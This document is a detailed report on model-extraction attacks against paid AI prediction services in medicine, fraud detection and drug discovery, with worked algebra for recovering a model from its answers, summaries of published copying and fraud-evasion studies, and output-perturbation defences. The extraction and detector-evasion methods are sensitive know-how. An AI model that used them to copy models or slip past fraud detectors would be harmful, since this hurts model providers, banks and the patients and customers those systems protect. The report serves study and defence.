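# Defences against model stealing for commercial AI models in medicine, fraud detection and drug discovery

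## How a model can be copied through its own answers

Model stealing, or model extraction, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from the answers it returns, without access to the original's files. The risk exists wherever a company sells a model's predictions but keeps the model itself. For example, a hospital sends in a scan and gets back a probability of disease, a bank sends payment details and gets a fraud score, and a chemist sends a molecular structure and gets a toxicity estimate. Each customer collects pairs of inputs and outputs, the kind of data people use to train models.

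The provider is the company that owns the original model, called the protected model, and sells access to it. A copier uses the protected model's answers, without permission, to train a substitute, called the copy. Training one model on another's outputs is a normal technique called distillation, which developers use to make large models smaller and cheaper. It becomes model stealing when the provider has not agreed to it.

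*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which customers reach the model through an interface on a cloud platform, typically pay per query, and never see its architecture (the layout of its parts) or its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). The provider cannot simply shut that interface, because customers pay for access to it.

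### Three queries that reveal a small model

Suppose a provider's fraud score is a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. It has two features. The first, x₁, is how far a payment exceeds the customer's usual spending, in thousands of dollars; x₂ is the distance from the customer's home, in thousands of kilometres. The model computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

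where the intercept b and the weights w₁ and w₂ are the provider's secret. The formula is easy to invert. The log-odds of the returned probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so every answer hands the copier one linear equation in three unknowns. Three well-chosen payments are enough:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Returned probability | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | b = −2 |
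| (1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b + w₁ = −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.731 | 1 | b + w₂ = 1 |

The intercept is −2, and subtracting it gives weights of 1 and 3. The copier can now score payments without querying the provider's model. For the input (1, 1), the log-odds are −2 + 1 + 3 = 2, so the probability is 0.881, the same value the provider's model would have returned for a fee.

The method comes from Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues' *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which turned an older theoretical question into an attack on commercial services. A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries recover it. On the paper's test models, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. The team also copied models it had trained in its own accounts on live services. A logistic regression on Amazon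 took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and a credit-risk decision tree on BigML took 1,150 queries. The number of queries didn't depend on the amount of training data, so a logistic regression with two features takes three queries to copy even if the provider trained it on ten million payments.

A label-only answer, which names the chosen class without a probability, would have blocked this calculation. With a cut-off at 0.5, the copier would have received "legitimate", "legitimate" and "fraud". Any number of models fit those labels, including one that ignores spending (intercept −1, weights 0 and 2). Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) state in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits of information, which is one bit for a fraud-or-not answer. However many labels the copier collected, they could not distinguish the original model from one with an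 intercept of −4 and weights of 2 and 6, which gives different probabilities but the same labels.

Labels alone still show where the line between fraud and legitimate payments runs, which is all a copier wants for many purposes. When Tramèr and colleagues withheld the probabilities from their attack on linear models, it needed about 2,050 queries on average. That was roughly 50 times as many as before, but the earlier number was very low.

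### Why copiers imitate neural networks instead of solving them

Models that analyse scans or molecular structures are usually neural networks, whose weights are harder to recover with algebra. A network consists of layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Inverting the final step no longer leaves a linear equation, because the unknown weights of one layer multiply those of the next, and the set of units that output zero changes from input to input.

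A copy can behave like the original even if its parameters are quite different. For example, doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving those coming out leaves every output unchanged, as does swapping two units within a layer. Biswas and colleagues rebuilt two small networks in 40 runs, with help from internal information that no customer would have. The copies matched the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 new inputs, but the researchers stress that such a match does not show that the parameters are the same.

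For some networks, cryptographers can recover a model that returns the same output as the original on every possible input. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces the progress from logistic regression in 2016, through networks with one or two hidden layers in 2020, to the paper's own work on convolutional networks, which are common in image analysis, when the attacker does not know the network's layout beforehand. But the largest network for which *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures has about 55,000 parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Recovering it took about 2²³ (8.4 million) queries, and each answer had to contain the network's raw numerical output. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues,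 2026) adds that the query-based methods rely on high-precision arithmetic and on relatively small or simple networks. These limits keep moving, so a provider would be unwise to treat them as protection. More importantly for this report, the same paper points out that an approximate copy is often good enough.

So copiers imitate. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, divide the work into three phases: preparing queries, collecting the answers, and training the copy. Training adjusts the copy g so as to shrink its total mismatch with the protected model f on the inputs queried,

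Σ loss(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)), summed over the queries x₁ to x_N.

Copying a model through its answers is ordinary machine learning, except that the provider's model labels the examples instead of a human. Training the copy requires inputs and the original model's answers to them. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that the copy does not need the original's architecture.

The query budget is the number of answers a copier can obtain. It depends on price, any account limits and the copier's patience. The inputs are called proxy data, and the copier usually gathers them from a different source than the provider's training set, such as public chest X-rays instead of the private hospital archive. A copier with no suitable data can generate artificial queries and use the answers to refine them, a variant that *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats separately.

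When a copier can make only a few queries, the accuracy of the copy depends heavily on the proxy data. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used 250 queries to copy a classifier of house-number photographs. The copy was 95.8% accurate, compared with 97.4% for the original. The conditions favoured the copier, who held all 73,257 of the provider's training images and lacked only the labels.

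The same team also tried to copy a much larger image model, with 193 million parameters, that its owner had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The proxy data were public images from ImageNet, a standard research collection. After about 1.3 million queries, the best copy listed the right class among its top five guesses 94.3% of the time, against 97.2% for the original. The same network trained on ImageNet's own public labels managed 93.7%, so the queries improved accuracy by only about half a percentage point. A copier gets labels from the provider, and these add little where good labels are already public. Diagnoses, confirmed frauds and laboratory measurements are seldom public, which suggests that copying is more useful in those fields. Researchers have also tested copying on medical, fraud-detection and drug-discovery models.

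### Accuracy and agreement

Those percentages measure accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model is right. Agreement, which the research literature calls fidelity, is the share of inputs on which the copy and the protected model give the same answer, right or wrong. Copies with the same accuracy can differ in agreement. If a fraud model classifies 950 of 1,000 payments correctly, a copy that reproduces all its answers, including the 50 mistakes, has 95% accuracy and 100% agreement. Another copy might also get 950 right but make its 50 mistakes on different payments. It would then differ from the original on 100 payments, so its agreement would be 90%.

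High agreement can also be weak evidence that a model has been copied. If the protected model flags one payment in a hundred, a model that never flags anything agrees with it 99% of the time.

A copy rarely agrees with the original on every input, even under ideal conditions. Training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect on a classifier of clothing images. Even a copy trained on the original's exact training images agreed with it on only about 93.4% of test images. Matching the original's random choices raised agreement only to 93.7%. On inputs of pure random noise, agreement fell to about 60%. An agreement figure therefore applies only to the kind of input it was measured on, and a copy that closely matches the original on typical patients may differ from it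 on unusual ones.

### What a copier wants

The measure that matters depends on the copier's purpose. A copier who wants a cheaper rival product, or wants to stop paying per query, cares about accuracy. The original's mistakes are of no use to customers, and a copy that avoided some of them would sell better. Copying is worthwhile when the queries and training cost less than the fees or development they replace. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes copycat models built at a fraction of the original cost. But for small neural networks with label-only answers, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 108,200 queries per model to reach 99% agreement, and they doubted that this would cost less than paying for normal use.

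A fraudster may want the copy to practise on. RAND calls such copies "training ranges", where an attacker can look for weaknesses before approaching the original. In the three-query example, the copy shows that a thousand kilometres of distance raises the log-odds three times as much as a thousand dollars of extra spending, which would help someone using a stolen card. The copy needs to agree with the original, including in its blind spots, because a trick that works only on the copy is no use. But the agreement need not be very high. Tramèr and colleagues cite concurrent work in which copies with only about 80% agreement were enough to find inputs that also fooled the original.

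The third aim is to learn about the training data. A model retains traces of the records it learned from, and many methods for extracting them work better or cost less when the attacker holds a copy of the model and can inspect it. One such method, membership inference, works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's, was in the training set. Tramèr and colleagues gave an early example of this advantage using another method, which reconstructs faces from a face-recognition model. Their model covered 40 people, and they estimated that reconstructing all 40 faces through the interface would have taken around 800,000 queries. Copying the model first took 41,216 queries, and the rest of the work happened offline, where the provider could neither see it nor charge for it.

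### Three defences, and a theft they do not prevent

Providers can act at three moments: before an answer leaves, while queries arrive, and after a suspect copy appears.

Output perturbation changes the returned answer or its probabilities to make them less useful for training a copy. Honest customers receive the altered answers too, and a poorly chosen perturbation can harm them more than the copier. In one small simulation in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022), the defence changed 14% of the labels that customers received, while the copy still agreed with the true model on 92% of inputs.

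In query monitoring, the provider checks accounts and their queries for signs of copying, so that it can slow, question or block a suspect before the copy is finished. This is less effective when the copier spreads the queries across many accounts, as in the 2026 campaigns against commercial language models.

A watermark is a hidden, testable signal that the provider places in a model's behaviour or outputs in the hope that it will reappear in a copy. It can give the provider evidence of where a suspect model came from, but it does not prevent copying.

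None of this prevents someone from taking the model itself. An employee with access to the servers, or an intruder who breaks into them, can copy the file that holds the model's parameters. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* classes this as direct model theft, distinct from extraction. The thief gets an exact copy without querying the model, so the provider cannot stop the theft by perturbing answers or monitoring queries. A watermark built into the model's behaviour would remain in the stolen copy and might help to identify it later. Preventing the theft requires ordinary security measures such as access controls, encryption, and limits on who can move large files.

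When a provider ships the model inside a device, such as a bedside monitor, whoever owns the device can also measure its electricity use as it computes and try to infer the model's parameters. Qaiss and colleagues simulated such attacks and found that extracting a neural network this way is much harder than extracting an encryption key. With unrealistically clean measurements, 5,000 recordings were enough to make a workable copy of a simple eight-layer network, but 200,000 were too few for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million recordings.

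## Copying tests on medical, fraud-detection and drug-discovery models

The evidence that copying works is uneven across the three fields. Researchers have copied medical models by querying them, as a dishonest customer would. In fraud detection, most research concerns criminals who build a stand-in for a bank's model to help them evade the real one. For drug discovery, the evidence is indirect because it comes from similar types of model working on unrelated data.

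### A gallbladder-cancer model copied with 5,000 labels

In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) tried to copy RadFormer, a neural network that classifies ultrasound images of the gallbladder as normal, benign or malignant. Its developers had trained it on 1,255 images from 218 patients. RadFormer is a research model whose files are public, but the team treated it as a paid service and limited themselves to 5,000 queries, each answered with only a label.

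The proxy data came from 64 public ultrasound videos, half of them showing malignant cases. The videos contain 15,800 frames, and the budget covered less than a third of them. The team's method, QueryWise, also uses the other 10,800. The copier first trains a preliminary copy on the labelled frames, uses it to estimate class probabilities for the unlabelled frames, and discards the low-confidence estimates. The copier then trains a second copy on the original model's labels and the remaining estimates. A model whose weights are a running average of the second copy's weights also supplies estimates, so they can improve during training without swinging from batch to batch.

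The second copy can learn from the estimates even though some are wrong and none hold new information about the original. It has to give sensible answers on three times as many images, which makes it less likely to learn quirks of the 5,000. An estimate of 96% malignant and 4% benign also gives slightly more information than the label "malignant" alone, because it shows which classes look alike.

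The best copy performed well, but not as well as the original. Below, sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or model detects, and specificity is the share of cancer-free images that it identifies as cancer-free.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFormer (the original) | 90.16% | 92.86% | 90.00% |
| Best copy | 77.05% | 90% | 76% |
| Radiologist A | 70.00% | 70.70% | 87.30% |
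| Radiologist B | 68.30% | 73.20% | 81.10% |

The comparison that Raj and colleagues stress, in which the copy was more accurate than both radiologists, is weaker than it looks. The models' accuracies are consistent with a test set of 122 images, of which the original got 110 right and the copy 94. With so few images, chance alone could shift the copy's score by about seven percentage points either way. The radiologists' scores come from an earlier paper and do not correspond to whole numbers of images out of 122, so the radiologists probably graded a different set. The copy also caught more cancers partly by raising more false alarms, flagging 24% of the cancer-free images against the radiologists' 13% and 19%.

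The 16-image gap between the copy and the original is too large to attribute to chance. The benefit of the unlabelled frames is less certain. When the team tried the method on four types of network, the number of correct answers rose each time, but by only one to seven images.

The most accurate copy agreed with RadFormer on 77% of the test images, while another copy, which was only 73% accurate, agreed on 80%.

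The team deliberately ignored the public videos' own labels, which were malignant or non-malignant. Training a model on those labels as a comparison would have shown how much of the copy's performance came from RadFormer and how much was achievable without it. For Jagielski and colleagues' large image model, the queries added very little. The queries probably added more here because the videos' labels are coarser than RadFormer's three classes, but nobody has measured the difference.

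Copying worked less well in the same team's second test. The protected model sorted lung ultrasound images into COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy, with an accuracy of 89.91%. Using 5,000 queries and 13,032 public lung images, the three copies reached between 63.87% and 65.97%. About half the images in the protected model's dataset show healthy lungs, so a model that always answered "healthy" would be right about half the time. The copy that used unlabelled images was the least accurate, and it recognised only 33% of the COVID-19 cases, compared with 83% for the protected model, which is too few for clinical use.

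Copying with 5,000 labels produced a fairly good cancer classifier and a poor COVID-19 one. It is hard to predict which result a given medical model would produce. Providers can't count on a poor copy, especially as the team tried three defences that alter the cancer model's answers and none worked against every copying method.

### A chest X-ray report writer copied with everyday photographs

CheXagent, an openly available medical model, writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report, whereas a classifier chooses among a few labels, so a copy of CheXagent has to learn both what to mention and how to phrase it. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) copied CheXagent with 1,500 queries and without any medical images.

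The proxy data came from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs of everyday things. CheXagent produces a report even when it is given a photograph of a mushroom and instructed to report on it as a radiologist. But these reports are short and repetitive and seldom mention disease, so a copy trained on them has few examples of abnormalities to learn from.

The team's method, ADA-STEAL, draws more varied reports from the original model. A general-purpose language model first writes plausible X-ray findings, most of them abnormal. The copier then alters each photograph slightly to push its own unfinished copy towards those findings. The altered photograph often has a similar effect on the original model. In one example, CheXagent reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes in an altered photograph of a mushroom. The copier trains on the new reports and repeats the process until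 the budget runs out.

The most relevant measure is the RadGraph score, which compares the clinical findings and the relations between them in a generated report with those in a radiologist's report on the same X-ray. The copier started from IDEFICS, a public model that can describe images but has no particular medical skill. On a test set of 590 X-rays, IDEFICS scored 0.3 before copying and 19.4 afterwards, 74% of CheXagent's 26.1. On a larger and more varied set, the copy reached 75% of CheXagent's score. A copy made by querying with unaltered photographs still scored 14.0 on the smaller set, so much of the gain came from ordinary querying.

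Shen and colleagues also report a copy that reached 99% of CheXagent's score. They started with CheXagent and reset only its language component to the public model it was built on, so the copy kept the part that reads X-rays. A customer who can only query the model would not have that part, so the 74% result is a better guide to what an outsider could do.

Even the 74% figure should be read with caution, because the original's own score is low. Measures of wording can also mislead, because a copy can write like a radiologist and still miss the findings. When the team copied a second medical model, Med-Flamingo, the copy's reports matched the radiologists' wording more closely than the original's did, but its RadGraph score was less than half as high (1.2 against 2.7).

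Real X-rays were worse starting images than photographs. On the larger test set, with a milder form of alteration, copying scored 7.9 when it started from X-rays and 14.1 when it started from CIFAR-100 photographs. The ADA-STEAL paper attributes this to the alterations, which distorted images that were already realistic. A copier who had real X-rays could use them unaltered, so the result is better evidence about ADA-STEAL than about the value of medical data. Images of random noise did not work at all.

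### Stand-ins for a bank's fraud detector

Most research on copying fraud detectors is about fraudsters who want to find out what the detector lets through. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) treats this kind of evasion as the critical threat. Fraudsters could also try to corrupt the bank's training data, but even many of them working together would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter among the huge number a bank processes every day.

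Copying a bank's fraud-detection model through its answers is much harder than copying a diagnostic service. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is so for credit cards. The fraudster learns only whether the payment went through. Every query is a real payment with a stolen or cloned card, and the fraudster can lose the use of that card if the payment is refused, so they cannot practise before attacking.

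The fraudster also sees only part of the model's input. In the three-query example, the copier chose both features. A real detector uses many features that the bank calculates from the history of the card and the shop terminal, such as the average amount spent over the past month. A fraudster with a stolen card number does not know these. The bank also keeps updating its model because spending patterns change, so a copy would go out of date.

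For these reasons, the stand-in model is usually trained on other transactions instead of the target's answers. *FRAUDability* (2023), for example, assumes that the attacker can collect data from a similar shop or platform. This shows what a fraudster could gain from an approximate copy, although it is not model stealing in the strict sense.

The most detailed test is in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), which used two sets of real transfers from a large banking group, about a million in total. The researchers trained six fraud detectors on the 2014–15 transfers, including Banksealer, a system the bank itself used. The simulated fraudster had only the 2012–13 transfers and knew nothing about the detectors. As a stand-in for them, the fraudster trained a random forest, a common type of model that combines the votes of many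 decision trees.

The fraudster also had a month of each victim's transaction history and could make payments from the victim's account, as malware on the victim's device might allow. For each planned theft, the fraudster generated payments with different timings, ran them through the stand-in, and submitted only those it classified as legitimate. The team assumed that the bank's staff could inspect the most suspicious 1% of transactions. The team tested three strategies, ranging from 20 payments of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000.

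| Detector | Submitted frauds that passed | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| Neural network | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Logistic regression | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Active learning (updated with analysts' feedback) | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Banksealer | 75–95% | 6–26% |

An "attack" in the last column means all the payments from one victim's account. The random forest let most individual frauds through, but it caught the fraudster at some point in at least two-thirds of the attacks. The authors regard this risk of being caught as a serious deterrent, along with the difficulty of obtaining a bank's data.

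Knowing which features the detector used helped attackers little, but when they had the detector itself, every fraud they submitted passed and the bank noticed none of the attacks. An exact copy would give a fraudster the same advantage. A rough stand-in is therefore enough to steal from a weakly protected bank, but against a good detector, most of the value lies in the last few points of agreement with the original, which are also the hardest to get from approve-or-decline answers.

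The experiment probably overstates somewhat how well a fraudster would do. Both sets of transfers came from the same bank, and the frauds were artificial, because the bank had removed the real ones. Carminati and colleagues add that banks can retrain their detectors more often, and on more data, than the team could.

A fraudster may not need to copy the model. Lunghi and colleagues built an attack that learns from refusals by trial and error. On simulated card payments, with the card and terminal histories hidden, it got 80% of its first 300 frauds past a neural network, and 97% over 4,000 attempts. Against a random forest, the figures were 24% and 28%. Few criminals have thousands of cards to practise with, and the detectors tested were simplified. Still, a bank that made its model impossible to copy would remain exposed to this attack. Random forests held up better than neural networks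 against both attacks, which suggests that the choice of detector matters at least as much as keeping it secret.

Some other studies give the attacker more than a bank would. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) tests whether card payments disguised to fool a logistic regression also fool a random forest, but both models learned from the same dataset. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trains a small neural network to imitate models that work on tables of data, then uses it to design inputs that the originals misjudge. This is model stealing in the full sense, but the attacker receives complete probabilities and may change any feature without checking that the result is a possible transaction.

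A paying customer is probably in the best position to copy a model. A shop or small bank that buys fraud scores sees the score itself instead of a refusal. Its queries are payments that it has to check anyway, and it later finds out which of them were fraudulent. If the seller explains its scores, the customer learns even more. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, reports that one common type of explanation reveals all the weights of a linear model in a single query. The fraudsters in the bank and credit-card studies had none of these advantages, so those results are weak evidence of how well a dishonest customer would do.

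### Drug discovery: valuable models and indirect evidence

Drug-discovery companies can sell predictions from several kinds of model. A property predictor takes a molecular structure and estimates, for instance, whether the compound is toxic or how strongly it will bind to a particular protein. A structure predictor takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and returns its three-dimensional shape. A protein-design model proposes new sequences that should have a requested shape or function.

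The laboratory data behind a drug-discovery model is usually what makes the model hard to replace. A person can label a photograph in seconds, but labelling a compound takes an experiment. Companies keep much of this data private, including results for failed compounds, from which a model can learn as much as from the successes.

A copier would hope to benefit from those experiments without running them. Inputs are easy to find, since public databases list millions of molecular structures. Copying a property predictor would be much like copying any other classifier or scoring model. A structure predictor returns the position of every atom, so each answer provides far more to train on than a label does. Design models return sequences, so they are more like the report-writing model.

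In *CEGA*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) name drug–target interaction prediction as a service at risk. Their method copies graph neural networks, which work on points joined by links. Chemists use these networks because a molecule can be represented in this way, with atoms as points and bonds as links. The researchers assume that the provider forbids bulk queries, so the copier has to choose a few at a time. The method favours points that are well connected, that differ from those already queried, and for which the current copy's predictions are uncertain. After each small batch, the copier retrains the copy and chooses again.

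With 20 queries per class, or 200 for a model with ten classes, the copies agreed with the originals on 78% to 96% of test points. Choosing the queries at random instead of strategically lowered agreement by only two to five percentage points.

But Wang and colleagues tested copying on six graphs of co-authorship, citations and products that people buy together, not on molecules or a commercial drug model. The models classified individual points within one large graph, and the copier already knew the features of the candidate points and the links between them. In drug discovery, each molecule is a separate small graph, and the prediction usually concerns the whole molecule. An author's research field is easy to guess from the co-authors, but two compounds that differ by a single atom can behave quite differently in the body. The 78–96% figure could therefore greatly overstate how well a toxicity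 model can be copied. Until someone reports a direct test, the evidence that commercial drug-discovery models are at risk rests on analogy.

The paper also describes a legitimate use. A hospital with incomplete records might want a local version of a model trained on a much larger collection. Copying the model with the provider's agreement would be ordinary distillation.

### How practical is copying?

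Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) asked in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* whether the copying of large models was a real threat or a "boogeyman". They repeated Knockoff nets, a well-known attack that queries an image classifier with ordinary photographs. With 100,000 photographs and the originals' full output probabilities, their copies kept between 75% and 97% of the originals' accuracy. The worst result was for the only medical model, which graded diabetic eye disease from retinal images. The original was 71.1% accurate and the copy 53.5%.

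The attack also depended on favourable conditions. It worked well when the original and the copy both started from public networks already trained to recognise images. For a traffic-sign model of that kind, the original was 98.1% accurate and the copy 94.8%. When the original was a small network that the team had trained from scratch, it was 91.5% accurate and the copy 54.5%. The two originals differed in more than their starting point, so this comparison does not show that the starting point caused the larger drop, but a model for colour photographs of animals and vehicles showed the same pattern.

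Returning only labels reduced the copy's accuracy most when the model had many classes. For a model that distinguished 200 species of bird, the copy's accuracy dropped from 54.8% to 18.0%. For the eye-disease model, which had five classes, it dropped only from 59.3% to 54.7% in the same tests. This suggests that the defence offers less protection in medicine and fraud detection, where a model often has just a few possible answers. The choice of images also affected accuracy. When the team used retina images to copy its other models, the copies were between 4% and 42% accurate.

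Atli and colleagues still concluded that a realistic copier could succeed. Someone copying a medical model knows what it is for and will look for medical images rather than unrelated photographs. With enough relevant unlabelled data, the copy improves and the copier's queries become hard to tell from an honest customer's.

The 2025 medical tests mostly support that conclusion. Raj and colleagues used a twentieth as many queries and received only labels, yet their copy kept 85% of the cancer model's accuracy. The COVID-19 result, at about 73%, shows that suitable images do not guarantee a good copy.

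Public pretrained models seem to be part of the explanation. All the copies of the cancer model started from networks that had already learned general image recognition. With the same method and budget, accuracy ranged from 65.57% to 77.05% depending on the network, a wider range than the unlabelled frames produced with any one network. The copier of CheXagent likewise began with a model that could already interpret pictures and write fluent English, so it only had to learn radiology from the 1,500 queries. Neither team trained a copy from scratch for comparison, so it is unknown how much pretraining helped. It may help most when the provider also built its product on a public model, as CheXagent's developers did, because the copier can then download much of the original and use the queries to learn the rest.

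## Returning less, or altered, information

The mildest form of output perturbation is to return less information, by rounding the probabilities or naming only the most likely class. The provider can also change the probabilities but keep the same class on top, or return a wrong class when a query looks suspicious. Each of these measures harms honest customers more than the one before.

Researchers have tested these defences mostly on standard collections of photographs, most commonly CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. The best medical evidence is a small test on the gallbladder-cancer model.

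### Rounding the probabilities or leaving them out

In the three-query example, a provider that rounded its fraud probabilities to two decimal places would return 0.12, 0.27 and 0.73. The copier would then calculate an intercept of −1.99 and weights of 1.00 and 2.99, almost exactly the true −2, 1 and 3. Rounding to one decimal place, which gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, distorts the result more, and the weight on spending comes out at 1.35 instead of 1. But the copy would still score the payment (1, 1) at 0.90, close to the true 0.88, and further queries would narrow the gap. Rounding alone does not generally stop cryptographers from recovering a neural network's parameters, according to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026).

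Rounding the probabilities that a network returns barely hinders someone training a copy to imitate it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *QUEEN*, used 50,000 queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 92.74% accurate. The copy was 87.42% accurate when trained on full probabilities, 86.77% when trained on probabilities rounded to one decimal place, and 83.78% when trained on labels alone.

Withholding probabilities reduces a copy's accuracy most when the model has many classes, as in Atli and colleagues' tests. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) found that withholding them lowered the copy's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by 23.4 points on photographs of 200 bird species.

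Returning less information also makes a model less useful to honest customers. A doctor who sees only a label cannot know whether the model put the probability of cancer at 51% or 99%, and a bank cannot pick out the most suspicious 1% of payments without scores to rank them by. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, reported that two commercial language-model services, from OpenAI and AI21, returned only 2% and 0.03% of the available probabilities. They argue that this harms customers who could have used the rest, and makes the models harder for outsiders to examine.

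Some drug-discovery models predict a number, such as binding strength, instead of a class. A provider can round this number but cannot withhold it and return only a label. The more elaborate defences below all work on class probabilities, so they would need adapting to protect such a model.

### Misdirecting the copy's training

Orekondy and colleagues' own defence, Maximum Angular Deviation, alters the probabilities so that they push the copy's training in the wrong direction. Training adjusts a copy in small steps. The copy computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With the usual measure of mismatch, called cross-entropy, the step that reduces the mismatch fastest changes the raw scores in proportion to

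returned probabilities − copy's current probabilities.

Suppose a diagnostic model gives three diagnoses probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and an unfinished copy predicts (0.40, 0.40, 0.20). If the provider returns the true output, the step is (0.30, −0.20, −0.10), which raises the first diagnosis and lowers the other two. If the provider returns (0.50, 0.05, 0.45) instead, the step becomes (0.10, −0.35, 0.25), which raises the third diagnosis when it should fall. The angle θ between the two steps is given by

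cos θ = (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.35 − 0.10 × 0.25) / (0.374 × 0.442) ≈ 0.454

where the denominator multiplies the lengths of the steps. This makes θ about 63 degrees. The first diagnosis is still on top, so a customer who reads only that line sees no difference. But the third diagnosis has risen from 10% to 45%.

The full method applies this idea to all the copy's parameters at once. Given the true output y, it looks for the returned output ỹ that maximises

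‖ Gᵀỹ / ‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

Each row of G describes how the copy's parameters would have to change to make one class more likely, so Gᵀy is the step that the true output would cause and Gᵀỹ the step that the altered output causes. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions, and the expression is largest when these are opposite. The returned output must still be a valid set of probabilities, and it must lie within an allowed distance of the true one:

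‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ ε

This distance is the sum of the absolute changes, which in the example is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.70. The provider can also require that the top class stay the same.

The provider can't see the copy, so it calculates G from a stand-in network. Orekondy and colleagues got the best results from a stand-in with random, untrained weights. To find ỹ, their solver compares the outputs that give a single class 100%, picks the one that would misdirect training most, and mixes it into the true output until the change reaches the allowance ε. For the raw scores in the example, with an allowance of 0.70 and no condition on the top class, it would return about (0.39, 0.55, 0.06). That turns the step by 103 degrees, and any turn of more than 90 degrees makes the copy slightly worse on that input. However, the provider would also be reporting the wrong diagnosis.

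The turns are usually much smaller in a real network. On CIFAR-10, an allowance of 1.0 turned the steps by an average of 24.9 degrees, even though the researchers calculated the alterations from the copy itself rather than a stand-in. A turn of that size slows training without reversing it, but the effect can add up over 50,000 queries. On the bird photographs, the defence reduced the copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the original's by about two points. On handwritten digits, the copy's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the original lost less than one point.

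Gradient Redirection, which Mazeika and colleagues developed, has a simpler aim. The provider chooses a direction z in which to push the copy's parameters, then maximises the part of the training step that points that way,

(Gᵀỹ) · z = ỹ · (Gz)

under the same limits on ỹ. The right-hand side shows why this is easier to solve. Gz contains one number per class, which measures how far extra probability on that class pushes the copy along z. The best solution adds ε/2 to the class with the highest number and takes the same amount from the class with the lowest, moving to the next-lowest if the first runs out.

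In the example, if z points directly away from the true step, the three numbers are −0.28, 0.22 and 0.12. With an allowance of 0.70, the provider moves 0.35 from the first diagnosis to the second and returns (0.35, 0.55, 0.10). The step turns by 120 degrees, compared with 103 for Maximum Angular Deviation's solver. This method also needs less computation, because finding the numbers takes about as long as three extra runs of the stand-in network, however many classes there are, whereas Maximum Angular Deviation needs a separate gradient for every class.

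In the complete defence, Mazeika and colleagues use the same z for every query, so the pushes add up instead of cancelling out. The table shows how accurate the copies are when the provider accepts a one-point loss in the original model's accuracy. The copier's photographs showed the same kinds of object as the provider's.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
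| Original, undefended | 94.0% | 75.0% | 81.4% |
| Copy, no defence | 91.0% | 64.5% | 59.7% |
| Copy, random alterations | 90.2% | 61.5% | 51.5% |
| Copy, Maximum Angular Deviation | 87.4% | 57.0% | 50.4% |
| Copy, Gradient Redirection | 83.6% | 56.6% | 45.9% |

Gradient Redirection did best on all three, but its lead over the older method was negligible on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 the copied model was still right five times out of six. The test also gave the provider an unrealistic advantage, because the provider's stand-in had trained on all the copier's queries before the provider returned any answers. A real provider has to answer queries as they arrive.

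### Copiers who ignore the probabilities

A defence that never changes the top class cannot affect a copier who discards the probabilities and trains on the labels, because an undefended model would return the same labels. When Orekondy and colleagues tested the version of their defence that preserves the top class, a copier who used only labels achieved up to the full accuracy of a copy made from an undefended model. The ordinary version, which changes some labels, lowered this copier's accuracy by nine points. Gradient Redirection also changes labels, and in most of its tests copiers did worse when they switched to using only labels.

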